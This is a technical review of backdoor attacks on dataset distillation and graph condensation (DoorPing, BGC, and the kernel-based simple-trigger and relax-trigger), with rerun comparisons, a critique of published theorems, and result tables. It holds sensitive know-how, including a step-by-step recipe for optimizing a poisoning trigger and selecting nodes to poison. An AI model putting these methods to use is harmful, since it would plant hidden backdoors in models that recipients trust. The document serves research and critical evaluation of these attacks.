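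The second rerun, by Yang and colleagues in *SNEAKDOOR*, shows another pattern. They tested DoorPing with fifty images per class and four distillation methods, averaging over five random seeds. The table compares their results for gradient matching with the original ones for the same number of images per class. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean test accuracy.

| Source data | Original result, AlexNet | Original result, ConvNet | 2026 rerun |
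|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.990 / 0.470 | 1.000 / 0.361 | 1.000 / 0.566 |
| STL10 | 0.861 / 0.471 | 0.998 / 0.421 | 0.227 / 0.598 |
| SVHN | 0.979 / 0.735 | 1.000 / 0.490 | 0.703 / 0.583 |

The two papers agree on CIFAR-10 but disagree sharply on STL10. Image size may explain the disagreement. STL10 photographs measure 96 by 96 pixels, and Liu and colleagues shrank them to 32 by 32. A 2×2 patch covers 0.39% of the smaller image, compared with 0.04% of the original. Yang and colleagues describe their datasets as varied in resolution, and their higher accuracy on STL10 would fit larger images, but they do not state the image size in their account of the experiment.

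Image size cannot be the whole explanation. With DataDAM, the same rerun had a success rate of 1.000 on STL10. DoorPing also failed on images that were originally 32 by 32. With IDM, the improved version of distribution matching, its success rate was 0.165 on CIFAR-10 and 0.061 on SVHN.

The distillation method seems to matter more. DoorPing scored 1.000 on all five datasets with DataDAM, but with IDM it scored at most 0.314 on every dataset except Fashion-MNIST. With plain distribution matching, it scored at least 0.988 on three datasets and at most 0.149 on the other two. Liu and colleagues designed DoorPing for methods that train a network on the synthetic images in every round. Plain distribution matching uses random, untrained networks, so anyone adapting the attack has to choose which network to optimize the trigger on. A poor choice could weaken the trigger, but that wouldn't explain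 the low scores with gradient matching, where DoorPing should need no adaptation.

The STL10 failure was also consistent, unlike the all-or-nothing results of Chung and colleagues. The success rate was near 0.227 for every seed, with a standard deviation of only 0.011. Clean accuracy varied by 0.001, far less than in the original experiments. The seeds may therefore have changed only the training of the downstream model, with each result based on a single distilled set. If so, the 0.227 could come from one unlucky distillation.

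The reruns confirm that DoorPing can plant an almost perfect backdoor in a very small distilled dataset, but they do not support the claim that it always does. Nobody has yet identified which difference in settings determines the outcome.

### The same idea for graphs

*Backdoor Graph Condensation* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) extends the continually updated trigger to graphs, which are networks of linked items, or nodes, such as scientific papers connected by citations. A graph neural network can classify each node using the features of that node and its neighbours. Graph condensation replaces a large graph with a small synthetic one for training such models. One method reduces the 153,932 training nodes of Reddit, a dataset of online posts, to 154 synthetic nodes while retaining 95.3% of the original performance.

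The attack, called BGC, again assumes a malicious provider who has the data and runs the condensation but does not know which model the customer will train. Its trigger is a group of four extra nodes attached to the node the attacker wants the model to misclassify. In each round, the attacker trains a stand-in model on the current condensed graph and updates a trigger generator. The attacker then attaches the generator's triggers to selected nodes in the original graph, labels those nodes as the target class, and updates the condensed graph.

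BGC differs from DoorPing in three ways. Its generator makes a different trigger for each node, whereas DoorPing uses one patch for all images in a round. The attacker trains the generator directly to make the stand-in model choose the target class, which avoids the gap in DoorPing's loss. BGC also selects which nodes to poison, while DoorPing picks its images at random.

The attacker is supposed to choose typical nodes without too many neighbours, because a false label on a well-connected node would disturb the nodes around it. However, the published formula scores each node by adding its distance from the centre of its cluster to a multiple of its number of links, and the attacker takes the nodes with the highest scores. With a positive multiplier, this would favour untypical, well-connected nodes, so the formula seems to contradict its stated purpose, as DoorPing's also seems to. Whichever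 rule the code follows, the selected nodes worked better than random ones in a comparison on Flickr, a dataset of online images.

Wu and colleagues tested four datasets and four condensation methods at three sizes each. Memory ran out in three cases, and in the other 45 the attack's success rate was between 95.5% and 100%. The same measure on clean models never exceeded 17.7%, and on Reddit it was below 0.5%, so the high success rates depended on the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell by at most about 1.5 percentage points. The attacker poisoned very little of the larger datasets. In Reddit, it was 180 nodes, or about 0.1% of the training nodes.

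The backdoor also worked well on other architectures. Across six types of model, the success rate was 100% on the two smaller datasets and at least 88.6% on the two larger ones. But accuracy sometimes fell sharply. On Citeseer, a citation network, it dropped from 71.3% to 47.7% for one architecture and from 70.7% to 53.6% for another, which a recipient would notice if they knew what accuracy to expect.

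Wu and colleagues also adapted DoorPing to graphs, using one trigger for all nodes. It worked well in some cases but never reached 88.9% with a condensation method based on kernel regression. On Citeseer, it reduced accuracy to 55.5%, compared with 73.8% for a clean model in the same setting. DoorPing was again a baseline for a rival method, and it was not designed for graphs.

Two defences weakened BGC without stopping it. The first removes the 20% of links in the condensed graph that connect the least similar nodes. The attack's success rate stayed at 65% or higher, and accuracy often fell steeply, in one case from 80.7% to 54.7%. The accuracy loss was smaller in one setting on Flickr, where removing links lowered the success rate from 99.6% to 70.1% and accuracy by only 1.2 points. The second takes a vote over randomly thinned versions of the graph, and it never lowered the success rate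 below 81%.

Like DoorPing, BGC requires the attacker to control the condensation process. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who cannot see inside the process, for example because it runs behind a commercial interface, could not update the trigger and would need a fixed one that survives condensation.

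## A kernel analysis of why a backdoor survives distillation

The DoorPing paper offers no theory of why its trigger survives distillation, and Chung and colleagues set out to supply one. They analysed what is essentially NaiveAttack with kernel inducing points (KIP) as the distillation method. A single formula gives a KIP model's predictions, so they could write down the backdoor's error and split it into parts.

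### Kernels and kernel ridge regression

A kernel is a function k(x, x') that takes two images and returns a number for how similar they are. One of the kernels that Nguyen, Chen and Lee (2020), in *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression*, used when they introduced KIP is

k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / d)

where ‖x − x'‖ is the distance between the two images, treated as lists of d pixel values. Two identical images have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they grow more different.

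A kernel has to meet two conditions. Swapping the two images must not change their similarity, and the matrix of similarities between any set of images must be positive semi-definite, which roughly means that the similarities have to be consistent with each other. For example, if every image has a similarity of 1 to itself, and B has a similarity of 0.99 to both A and C, then A and C must have a similarity of at least 0.96. Under these conditions, each image corresponds to a vector in some space, often with very many dimensions, and k is the inner product of two such vectors. If k(x, x) = 1 for every image, the kernel is normalized, which means that all the vectors have length 1 and k is the cosine of the angle between them.

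A kernel also defines a family of models, each a weighted sum of similarities to particular images, such as f(x) = 2k(x, a) − 3k(x, b). These sums and their limits form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Every function in the space has a size ‖f‖, which is large if the function changes sharply between similar images.

Kernel ridge regression looks in this space for the function that minimizes

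(1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

where the N training images xᵢ have labels yᵢ. The first term is the average squared error. The second penalizes large functions, and the number λ, called the ridge, sets the size of the penalty. Neural networks need thousands of training steps to approach a solution, but this problem has an exact one:

f(x) = k(x, X) [K + NλI]⁻¹ Y

Here k(x, X) lists the similarities between the new image x and each training image, K is the matrix of similarities among the training images, I is the identity matrix, and Y holds the labels. The prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities in k(x, X), and the matrix inverse sets the weights so that near-duplicate training images do not count twice. With a normalized kernel and a single training image s labelled +1, the formula reduces to f(x) = k(x, s)/(1 + λ). If λ = 0.1, an image whose similarity to s is 0.8 scores 0.73.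 For a task with ten classes, the method runs ten regressions and picks the class with the highest score.

### The neural tangent kernel

Kernel regression can say something about neural networks because one particular kernel imitates them. The neural tangent kernel compares two images by the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights θ:

k(x, x') = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x')

The neural tangent kernel for two images is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output on each image, taken with respect to the weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on one image also changes the output for the other. In an ordinary network, the kernel changes during training, but in an extremely wide network, each weight moves so little from its random starting value that the kernel stays almost fixed. Training such a network with squared error then gives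 nearly the same predictions as kernel regression with its neural tangent kernel.

Chung and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel of a three-layer network in their experiments. They proved their theorems for any kernel but did not address how to choose one. In practice, computation limits the choice. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the computation these kernels require grows with the square of the number of pixels for convolutional networks, and with its fourth power if the network has pooling layers. They could therefore use only shallow networks when they optimized images.

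### How KIP removes the inner loop

In two-level distillation, the outer loop has to trace each pixel's influence back through the inner training steps. *Generalized Kernel Inducing Points by Duality Gap for Dataset Distillation* (2025) compares this with training a recurrent network, where the gradient can explode or vanish over many steps.

KIP replaces the inner loop with the formula for kernel ridge regression. It minimizes

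L = ½ ‖Y_t − K_ts [K_ss + λI]⁻¹ Y_s‖²

where t stands for the source images, s for the synthetic ones, K_ts for the similarities between the two groups and K_ss for those among the synthetic images. Everything after the minus sign is the prediction that a model trained on the synthetic images would make for the source images. Only one optimization remains, over the synthetic images and sometimes their labels. With 100 synthetic images, the matrix to invert measures only 100 by 100.

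In a simple example, two synthetic images labelled +1 and −1 have no similarity to each other, and the ridge is zero. A source image labelled +1 has similarities of 0.7 and 0.2 to them, so its score is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25. KIP lowers this error by changing the pixels of the first synthetic image to make it more similar to the source image, and those of the second to make it less similar, while balancing this against the errors on all the other source images.

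Nguyen and colleagues report that KIP came within 10% of its final accuracy after about a hundred steps, which took around ten minutes on one graphics processor. On CIFAR-10, kernel regression with the kernel given above reached 15.7% accuracy from ten randomly chosen photographs, 39.9% from ten KIP images, and 49.3% from 100 KIP images.

### Splitting the backdoor's error

Suppose the poisoned source data contain N_A clean images and N_B triggered ones, or N in total. The analysis compares two models. One, f_all, is the kernel model trained on all N images. The other, f_S, is the kernel model trained on the distilled set S. For a backdoor to work, f_S must have a low error on new triggered images. Chung and colleagues break this error down as follows:

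error on new triggered images = error on the N_B triggered images + generalization gap

error on the N_B triggered images ≤ (N / N_B) × (projection loss + conflict loss)

The first line is a definition, since the generalization gap is the difference between the other two quantities. The second introduces the two losses:

projection loss = min over S of (1/N) Σ ‖f_S(xᵢ) − f_all(xᵢ)‖²

conflict loss = (1/N) Σ ‖f_all(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

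Both sums run over all N images. Conflict loss is the error that remains even with all the data, because the clean and triggered images require incompatible answers. Projection loss is the further error from imitating the full-data model with only a few synthetic images. Chung and colleagues compare this to squeezing a 10,000-word article into a 100-word abstract, which loses little only if the article is simple. The same split applies to clean images, with N_A in place of N_B.

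The argument assumes that distillation finds the best possible synthetic images. KIP searches for them by gradient descent, and Nguyen and colleagues' proof that it reaches the best solution covers only linear kernels, under some conditions.

The factor N/N_B appears because the two losses are averages over the whole dataset, while in the worst case all of the error falls on the triggered images. If those images make up half the data, the factor is 2. At the usual poisoning ratio of 1%, it is 100, so projection and conflict losses that add up to 0.01 still allow an average squared error of 1 on the triggered images.

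The inequality also needs a factor of 2 on its right-hand side, which Chung and colleagues leave out. Suppose a triggered image should score 1, the full-data model scores it 0.5 and the distilled model scores it 0. The conflict part is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and the projection part is (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25, for a total of 0.5. But the distilled model's actual error is (1 − 0)² = 1. The total is too small because squared distances don't obey the triangle inequality as plain distances do. The factor is 2 because (a + b)² can be as large as 2a² + 2b². This weakens the bound but does not change which quantities appear in it.

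### Conflict loss

With kernel ridge regression, the conflict loss has an exact formula:

conflict loss = (1/N) ‖Y − K[K + NλI]⁻¹ Y‖²

This is the average squared difference between the labels in the poisoned data and the labels the regression predicts for the same images after training on all of that data.

Two images are enough to show how it behaves. Take a clean image labelled +1 and its triggered copy labelled −1, with a normalized kernel and a similarity of r between them. The full-data model gives the clean image a score of (1 − r)/(1 − r + Nλ) and the triggered image the negative of that score. Each falls short of its label by Nλ/(1 − r + Nλ), so

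conflict loss = (Nλ / (1 − r + Nλ))²

With Nλ = 0.1, the results are:

| Similarity r | Score of the clean image | Conflict loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

When the trigger hardly changes the image, the model has to give opposite answers to nearly identical inputs, and the ridge penalizes the sharp change this requires. At r = 0.99, the model's score is close to zero on both inputs. Chung and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a dataset that labels dogs 0 and cats 1 in its clean part, and the reverse in its malicious part. If nothing in the pictures shows which part they belong to, no model can fit both parts. A good trigger avoids this conflict by making a large change to the image as measured by the kernel, though the change may look small to people.

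The conflict loss depends heavily on the ridge. For the distilled set, Nguyen and colleagues use a ridge equivalent to adding 10⁻⁶ to each self-similarity of a normalized kernel. If Nλ were that small in the example, the conflict loss at r = 0.99 would be about 10⁻⁸ instead of 0.83. The model could then tell the two images apart almost perfectly, and clean and triggered images would conflict only if they were nearly identical. A real dataset has thousands of images, and some combinations of them are much harder to separate than this pair, so the loss would not be as close to zero.

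The name is also slightly misleading, because the formula measures all the error that the full-data model makes on its own training images, including any on cats that look like dogs. To find how much of that error a trigger causes, one would have to subtract the same quantity for the clean data.

Theorem 1 gives an upper bound:

conflict loss ≤ (1/N) (Tr(I − K[K + NλI]⁻¹))² ‖Y‖²

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The similarity matrix divides the data into N independent patterns, and the regression leaves part of each unlearned. The unlearned fraction depends on how strong the pattern is compared with Nλ, and the trace adds up these fractions. In the two-image example with r = 0.5, the fractions are 0.17 and 0.06. The square of their sum is about 0.05, which is a reasonable bound on the true value of 0.03.

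The bound is nearly always useless for a large dataset. A model that outputs zero for every image has an error of ‖Y‖²/N, so the bound is uninformative once the trace exceeds 1. With 50,000 images and an average unlearned fraction of 0.001, the trace is 50, and the theorem guarantees only that the loss is less than 2,500 times that of the model that outputs zero. The proof would also have worked with the largest single fraction, which is never above 1, in place of the sum. Chung and colleagues do not rely on the bound when they design triggers, because they can compute the exact formula with a similar amount of computation.

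### Projection loss

A model trained on the distilled set is a weighted sum of similarities to the synthetic images. It can reproduce the full-data model only to the extent that these similarities can approximate similarities to the real images. Chung and colleagues prove that each real image's similarity function splits into a part that the synthetic images can represent and a remainder orthogonal to everything they can represent.

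Take a single synthetic image s and a normalized kernel. The vector of a real image x has length 1, and the part of it that lies along the vector of s has length k(s, x). By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the remainder is

1 − k(s, x)²

The synthetic image misses 2% of x at a similarity of 0.99, 19% at 0.9, and 75% at 0.5. A distilled set with many images misses less because a combination of several of them can approximate x more closely.

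However, synthetic images can represent the original images well and still lose the backdoor. If r = 0.99, a synthetic image exactly halfway between a clean image and its triggered copy misses only 0.5% of each. But it is equally similar to both and contains none of the difference between them, which is where the backdoor lies. A model trained on it alone therefore gives both images the same score.

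Theorem 2 allows for this by weighting each remainder. The full-data model is a sum of similarities with weights α, and images that the model must separate from close neighbours have large weights. In the two-image example with Nλ = 0.1, the weights are ±1.7 at r = 0.5 and ±9.1 at r = 0.99. The theorem reads

projection loss ≤ Σᵢ min over X_S of Σⱼ (|αᵢⱼ|²/N) ‖k(X, xᵢ) − k(X, X_S) k(X_S, X_S)⁻¹ k(X_S, xᵢ)‖²

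where X holds all the source images, X_S holds the synthetic ones, i runs over the source images and j over the classes. The expression between the double bars is the remainder of image xᵢ, evaluated at every source image. In words, the theorem adds up what the synthetic images cannot represent, giving more weight to the images that matter most to the model.

As printed, the theorem cannot be right, because the minimum is inside the sum. This allows a different choice of synthetic images for every source image, as though the attacker could make a separate distilled set for each one. The best choice for xᵢ includes a copy of xᵢ, which makes its remainder zero. Every term then vanishes, and the theorem would mean that distillation never loses anything. The mistake comes from a step in the proof that replaces the minimum of a sum with a sum of separate minimums, which can only be smaller. The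 same step splits the square of a sum into a sum of squares, which requires a factor of N. A correct version chooses one set of synthetic images for all the source images and multiplies the right-hand side by N:

projection loss ≤ min over X_S of Σᵢ Σⱼ |αᵢⱼ|² ‖k(X, xᵢ) − k(X, X_S) k(X_S, X_S)⁻¹ k(X_S, xᵢ)‖²

This also assumes that distillation can set the synthetic labels freely. The error has little effect on the attack Chung and colleagues build from the theorem, because in the attack they fix a single synthetic set in advance.

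Nguyen and colleagues had already derived an exact result that avoids both the weights and the split. With adjustable labels, the model can produce only certain combinations of predictions for the source images from a given set of synthetic images. The lowest loss that KIP can reach is half the squared distance between the true labels and the nearest combination that any set of synthetic images can produce. For poisoned data, the labels include the false ones on the triggered images, so this distance covers both conflict and projection. The distance is hard to compute because it requires searching all possible sets of synthetic images.

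The division between the two losses is partly arbitrary. Suppose the distilled set contains only a copy of either the clean image or the triggered one, with r = 0.99. The distilled model can barely separate them, so its average error is close to 1. If Nλ = 0.1, the conflict loss is 0.83 and the projection loss is only 0.008, because the full-data model has not learned the difference either. If Nλ = 10⁻⁶, the conflict loss is almost zero and the projection loss is almost 1. The attacker never needs to train the full-data model, so its ridge can be chosen freely in the analysis, and that choice determines which of the two losses accounts for most of the error.

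### How many synthetic images a backdoor needs

Chung and colleagues do not say how many synthetic images are enough to hold a backdoor. Other work on kernel regression comes closer to an answer, though only for ordinary data. Nguyen and colleagues show that, with a linear kernel and a small enough ridge, KIP needs only as many synthetic images as there are classes to recover a least-squares classifier for its target data. If those data are poisoned, ten images can hold everything a linear ten-class model learns from them, including any backdoor.

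For some more flexible kernels, Maalouf, Tukan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets*, relate the required number to the effective degrees of freedom:

d = Tr(K[K + NλI]⁻¹)

The quantity d measures how many distinct patterns the regression can learn from the data. For two images with Nλ = 0.1, d is 1.77 when their similarity is 0.5 but only 1.04 when it is 0.99, because two near-copies add little more than one image. Maalouf and colleagues prove that some distilled set, with a size on the order of d log d, gives predictions on the source images that differ from those of the full-data model by at most 8λ in average squared error. The proof covers kernels that depend only on the difference between two images, such as the exponential one above. It also leaves a gap of some practical importance, because regression on the distilled set would not necessarily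 find the function that achieves this accuracy.

The count may explain why some triggers should be easier to distil than others. An opaque trigger that covers the entire picture makes all triggered images identical, so they add at most one degree of freedom, however many there are. A small patch leaves most of each image visible, so the model has to recognize the patch on thousands of different backgrounds.

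Theorem 1 fits distillation poorly. The trace in its bound equals N − d, where d is again the number of effective degrees of freedom, so the bound is useful only if d is greater than N − 1. The data would then have almost as many effective degrees of freedom as images, and the result of Maalouf and colleagues would not guarantee any compression.

In *Provable and Efficient Dataset Distillation for Kernel Ridge Regression*, Chen, Huang and Weng (2024) developed algorithms with guarantees for the same kind of model. They report that their method outperforms KIP with much less computation when every point in the kernel's vector space corresponds to some input. Without that condition, the ideal synthetic vector, such as the halfway point in the earlier example, may not correspond to any picture.

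### Generalization gap

The backdoor must also work on triggered images that were not in the source data. Theorem 3 adapts a standard result from learning theory. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

generalization gap ≤ 2R + 3LΓ √(log(2/δ) / (2N))

Here N is the number of examples of the kind in question, which is N_B for the backdoor. R is the empirical Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family of models could fit random noise on these examples. L limits how quickly the squared error can change as an example changes, and Γ is the largest distance between any two examples. If all triggered images are close together, a new one can't differ much from those already in the data, so the model should handle it the same way.

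Chung and colleagues set R aside, because the usual limit on it does not depend on the trigger, and concentrate on Γ. The trigger formula shows what happens to distances. If the attacker applies the same mask m and trigger T to two images, the results differ by

x₁' − x₂' = (1 − m)(x₁ − x₂)

The trigger cancels out, so the two images become identical where the mask is 1, and an opaque trigger over the entire picture reduces Γ to zero. On this basis, Chung and colleagues attribute the success of larger triggers to a smaller generalization gap.

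By the formula, a uniform mask of 0.3 reduces Γ to 0.7 of its original value, not to 0.3 as they write. For example, with a white trigger, pixel values of 0.4 and 0.9 become 0.58 and 0.93, so their difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.35. The faint trigger therefore brings the images together much less than they state. This strengthens their argument that such a trigger also needs the other two terms, which is the idea behind their optimized attack.

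Γ also changes too little to explain their results for small patches. If the differences between two images are spread evenly, a 2×2 patch on a CIFAR-10 image leaves 99.8% of the distance between them and an 8×8 patch leaves 96.8%. Between these two sizes, the bound falls by about 3% at most, but the attack's failure rate on triggered images dropped from 34% to under 2%. A larger patch also makes triggered images less similar to clean ones and easier to represent, so lower conflict and projection losses are at least as good an explanation.

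The bound is loose in absolute terms too. For 500 triggered images and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.18 × LΓ. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Γ can be as large as 55 for images of this size, which would make the term about 10 × L. Chung and colleagues do not estimate L.

They also argue that the generalization gap is irrelevant to clean test accuracy, because changing the trigger doesn't change the bound for clean images. But the gap itself can still change, because it depends on the distilled model, and a different trigger produces a different model.

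### What the bounds guarantee

The theorems are about squared error, but a low squared error also guarantees a high success rate, which is what attackers care about. For a triggered image, the target class should score 1 and every other class 0. The image is misclassified only if some other class scores at least as high as the target class. The squared error is then at least 0.5, with the minimum reached when both classes score 0.5 and the rest score 0. The share of failures is therefore at most twice the average squared error, so an average error of 0.05 would guarantee a success rate of at least 90%.

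The analysis cannot guarantee anything close to that for the experiments it is meant to explain. Its two losses are averages over the whole poisoned dataset, so mistakes on ordinary images raise the bound for triggered ones. On CIFAR-10 with 100 distilled images, the KIP model had a clean accuracy of about 42%. If it did about as well on the source images, it misclassified 58% of the clean ones, so its average squared error on them was at least 0.29. Suppose half of the dataset is triggered and the model makes no errors on that half. The average over the whole set is then at least 0.145, and the factor N/N_B doubles it to 0.29. This allows 58% of triggered images to fail, so the guaranteed success rate is at most 42%, before counting any generalization gap. The actual rate was 65.7% with the smallest patch and higher with larger ones. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, the bound would guarantee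 nothing.

A loose bound can still include the relevant quantities, and a backdoor plausibly survives better when its images conflict less with the clean ones and are easier to represent. But lowering an upper limit on the error need not lower the error itself, and if both fall, the error may have fallen for another reason. A more direct test would calculate the conflict loss, an estimate of the projection loss and the generalization gap for many triggers, and check which of them predicts the success rate. Chung and colleagues report the success rates and accuracies of their attacks but not these three values.

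### From kernels to trained networks

A recipient will probably train an ordinary neural network on the distilled set, which the neural tangent kernel only approximates. A network of realistic width changes its features as it learns, whereas the kernel's measure of similarity is fixed from the start. Nguyen and colleagues measured the resulting drop in accuracy for clean data. They distilled CIFAR-10 using the kernel of a network with one hidden layer, then trained a network of that type on the distilled images. With 100 images, the network reached 45.7% accuracy, compared with 49.1% for kernel regression. With 500 images, the figures were 46.9% and 52.1%.

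Backdoors can lose far more of their effectiveness when the model changes. The 8×8 patch of Chung and colleagues had a success rate of 98.3% with the kernel model but only 13.4% with a ResNet, about as low as their 2×2 patch. This drop shows that the three terms, as calculated for one kernel, are a poor guide to what another model will learn. It does not isolate the error of the approximation, because a ResNet differs from the three-layer network behind the kernel in architecture as well as width.

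Part of the problem may be that the synthetic images adapt too closely to the kernel. Nguyen and colleagues observed this overfitting on clean data. Their images transferred better to other models when each step used a few hundred or a few thousand source images instead of a larger batch. Drawing a kernel at random from six at each step also gave better average results across kernels than using any one of them throughout. An attacker could try both measures to make a backdoor less dependent on the recipient's architecture, but the theorems of Chung and colleagues only cover models that share one kernel.

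The analysis also applies only to distillation methods that directly minimize the downstream model's error. Gradient matching and distribution matching optimize other quantities, so the three-part account does not explain why NaiveAttack so often failed with gradient matching. For distribution matching, Yang and colleagues later used the same kind of function space in *SNEAKDOOR* to limit how far poisoning can change the distilled set, but their theorems concern how well the attack is hidden and do not test the three-part account of why a backdoor survives.

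## Triggers designed from the kernel analysis and how they performed

Chung and colleagues used their analysis to design two triggers, so the triggers also test the analysis. They designed simple-trigger to reduce only the generalization gap, and relax-trigger to reduce the conflict and projection losses as well.

### Simple-trigger

Simple-trigger is an opaque patch enlarged until it fills the image. The patch is white by default, but in theory any pattern would work because the bound on the generalization gap does not depend on the pattern. Chung and colleagues tested white squares of five sizes, using KIP for distillation and the same kernel model downstream. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then clean test accuracy, in percent.

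| Patch | CIFAR-10, 100 images | CIFAR-10, 500 images | GTSRB, 430 images | GTSRB, 2,150 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 42.6 | – / 44.5 | – / 69.3 | – / 72.1 |
| 2×2 | 65.7 / 41.8 | 82.4 / 43.9 | 74.1 / 67.1 | 76.8 / 70.9 |
| 4×4 | 90.6 / 41.5 | 92.9 / 43.9 | 81.5 / 67.0 | 81.9 / 70.9 |
| 8×8 | 98.3 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 43.6 | 89.6 / 67.0 | 90.5 / 70.9 |
| 16×16 | 99.9 / 41.6 | 99.9 / 43.7 | 98.4 / 67.1 | 98.9 / 71.0 |
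| 32×32 | 100 / 41.7 | 100 / 43.7 | 100 / 67.6 | 100 / 71.3 |

Enlarging the trigger raised the success rate every time, as the theory predicts. But the bound on the generalization gap shrinks too little to explain the improvement, even for larger patches. If the differences between two images are spread evenly across their pixels, applying the same 16×16 patch to both still leaves 87% of the distance between them.

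The gap may have been small for every patch. According to the pseudocode and settings, each of the 1,000 distillation steps on CIFAR-10 used 100 clean and 100 triggered images, so KIP used each of the 50,000 triggered images only about twice and had little opportunity to memorize them. If the 2×2 patch failed on a third of new triggered images, it probably failed on about a third of the ones used in distillation too. Chung and colleagues report only the rate on new images, so their results can't confirm this.

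### Why the full-size patch is a degenerate case

When the mask is 1 everywhere, the trigger formula reduces to x' = T, so images of a frog, a truck and a ship all become the same white square. Testing the trigger on 10,000 images then repeats the same test 10,000 times, so any single model must score either 0% or 100%. For a ResNet trained on 430 distilled traffic signs, the average success rate was 66.67% with a standard deviation of 47.14 points, which is exactly what two scores of 100% and one of 0% produce.

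A trigger that covers the whole picture barely tests whether triggers survive distillation, since the distilled set only has to associate one blank picture with the target class. It also poses little threat, because an attacker who can replace the entire input could submit a real picture from the target class instead. The 16×16 patch is better evidence because it leaves three quarters of the picture visible and still succeeds almost every time with the kernel model.

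### Accuracy and the share of poisoned data

Chung and colleagues' results show no sign of the trade-off between patch size and clean accuracy that Liu and colleagues described. The KIP backdoors lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points, but the drop hardly depended on patch size. As the patch grew from 2×2 to 4×4, the range that both groups tested, accuracy never fell by more than 0.3 points.

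However, the two groups seem to have poisoned very different shares of the data. Liu and colleagues usually poisoned 1%, whereas the KIP pseudocode implies 50%. Chung and colleagues write that an attacker usually wants far fewer triggered images than clean ones, but their algorithm makes a triggered copy of every source image.

This could explain why patch size made so little difference to accuracy. With so many triggered images, the distilled set has to use some of its capacity for the backdoor even when the patch is tiny, so most of the accuracy loss may already occur at 2×2. At a 1% ratio, a tiny patch can have little effect on the distilled set, and accuracy may drop only when the patch is large enough to learn. The distillation methods and downstream models also differed, and accuracy barely changed in some of the earlier experiments too. The KIP results show that the trade-off is not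 universal, but not that the earlier finding was wrong. Repeating the KIP experiment with 1% of the images poisoned would be a fairer comparison.

### How relax-trigger works

Relax-trigger covers the whole image but uses a mask of 0.3, so the original picture shows through. Triggered images stay different from one another, and the generalization gap no longer disappears. Chung and colleagues therefore choose the pattern's pixels to reduce the other two losses:

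1. The attacker distils the clean source data with KIP and keeps the result, S_A.
2. The attacker draws a batch of clean images and a second batch to poison, lays the current pattern over the second batch and changes its labels to the target class.
3. The attacker calculates the conflict and projection terms for the two batches together and adjusts the pattern to lower their weighted sum.
4. After many repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the attacker poisons the source data with the finished pattern and distils it in the usual way.

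In the notation of the kernel analysis, the pattern is

T* = arg min over T of { Σᵢ Σⱼ |αᵢⱼ|² ‖k(X, xᵢ) − k(X, S_A) k(S_A, S_A)⁻¹ k(S_A, xᵢ)‖² + ρ ‖Y − K[K + NλI]⁻¹ Y‖² }

The first term measures what the clean distilled images cannot represent, the second is the conflict loss without its constant factor, and ρ sets the balance between them.

Keeping S_A fixed avoids a two-level optimization. The true projection loss depends on the best synthetic set for the poisoned data, which changes whenever the trigger changes, so the attacker would have to distil again after every adjustment. No fixed set can give a lower loss than the best one, so the loss computed with S_A is an upper limit on the true loss. The attacker distils only twice, once before designing the trigger and once after. Chung and colleagues present this as faster than DoorPing, but they do not report running times.

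Suppose the optimization reduced both losses to zero with this fixed set. The model trained on all the poisoned data would then fit every label, and it would also be a weighted sum of similarities to the clean distilled images. With 50,000 ordinary images to fit and only 100 weights per class, there would normally be only one such sum, and an ideal clean distillation would already have found it. A model trained on the clean distilled set would therefore also send triggered images to the target class, so the attacker would not need a backdoor.

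In practice, losses stay well above zero, but the optimization still favours patterns that fool clean models. Chung and colleagues do not report relax-trigger's success rate on a clean model, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from the distilled set.

### Results with the kernel model

With 100 distilled CIFAR-10 images, relax-trigger had a success rate of 100%, compared with 75.9% for a plain white overlay with the same mask. Clean accuracy was 41.7% with relax-trigger and 41.4% with the overlay. On GTSRB with 430 images, the success rates were 95.3% and 62.7%, and clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher with relax-trigger.

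This comparison tests the theory better than simple-trigger does. Both overlays bring the triggered images together by the same amount, so the distance in the bound on the generalization gap is the same for both. The improvement must come from something else, plausibly lower conflict. A white overlay only makes a picture paler, and some ordinary photographs are already pale, so it is easier to confuse with an ordinary image than a distinctive pattern is. The white overlay also did no better with five times as many distilled images, at 75.8% on CIFAR-10 and 62.7% on GTSRB, so its performance was probably not limited by a lack of space in the distilled set.

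Chung and colleagues do not test an arbitrary high-contrast pattern with the same mask, so the improvement might come from having any pattern. They also do not optimize each loss alone, which would show whether both are necessary.

They also state that relax-trigger achieves higher accuracy and success rates than DoorPing. This is true of their main comparison, but not of their larger distilled traffic-sign sets. With 30 images per class, DoorPing had a success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 81.6%, while relax-trigger had 95.7% and 71.3%. On CIFAR-10, relax-trigger was better on both measures at every size where they tested both attacks.

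A further experiment used ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes at a resolution of 128×128 pixels. Both triggers scored 100%, but clean accuracy was only 15% to 17%, compared with 10% for random guessing. A recipient would have no use for such a model, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the attack works on larger images.

### Training a different model on the distilled images

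The kernel model is the easiest test for relax-trigger because the attacker optimized both the pattern and the distilled images for that model. Chung and colleagues also trained a ResNet on the distilled sets. The table compares attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Trigger | Kernel model, 100 images | ResNet, 100 images | Kernel model, 500 images | ResNet, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
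| 2×2 patch | 65.7 | 14.0 | 82.4 | 25.7 |
| 4×4 patch | 90.6 | 25.3 | 92.9 | 31.1 |
| 8×8 patch | 98.3 | 13.4 | 98.2 | 51.7 |
| 16×16 patch | 99.9 | 81.3 | 99.9 | 85.7 |
| Relax-trigger | 100 | 42.1 | 100 | 90.9 |

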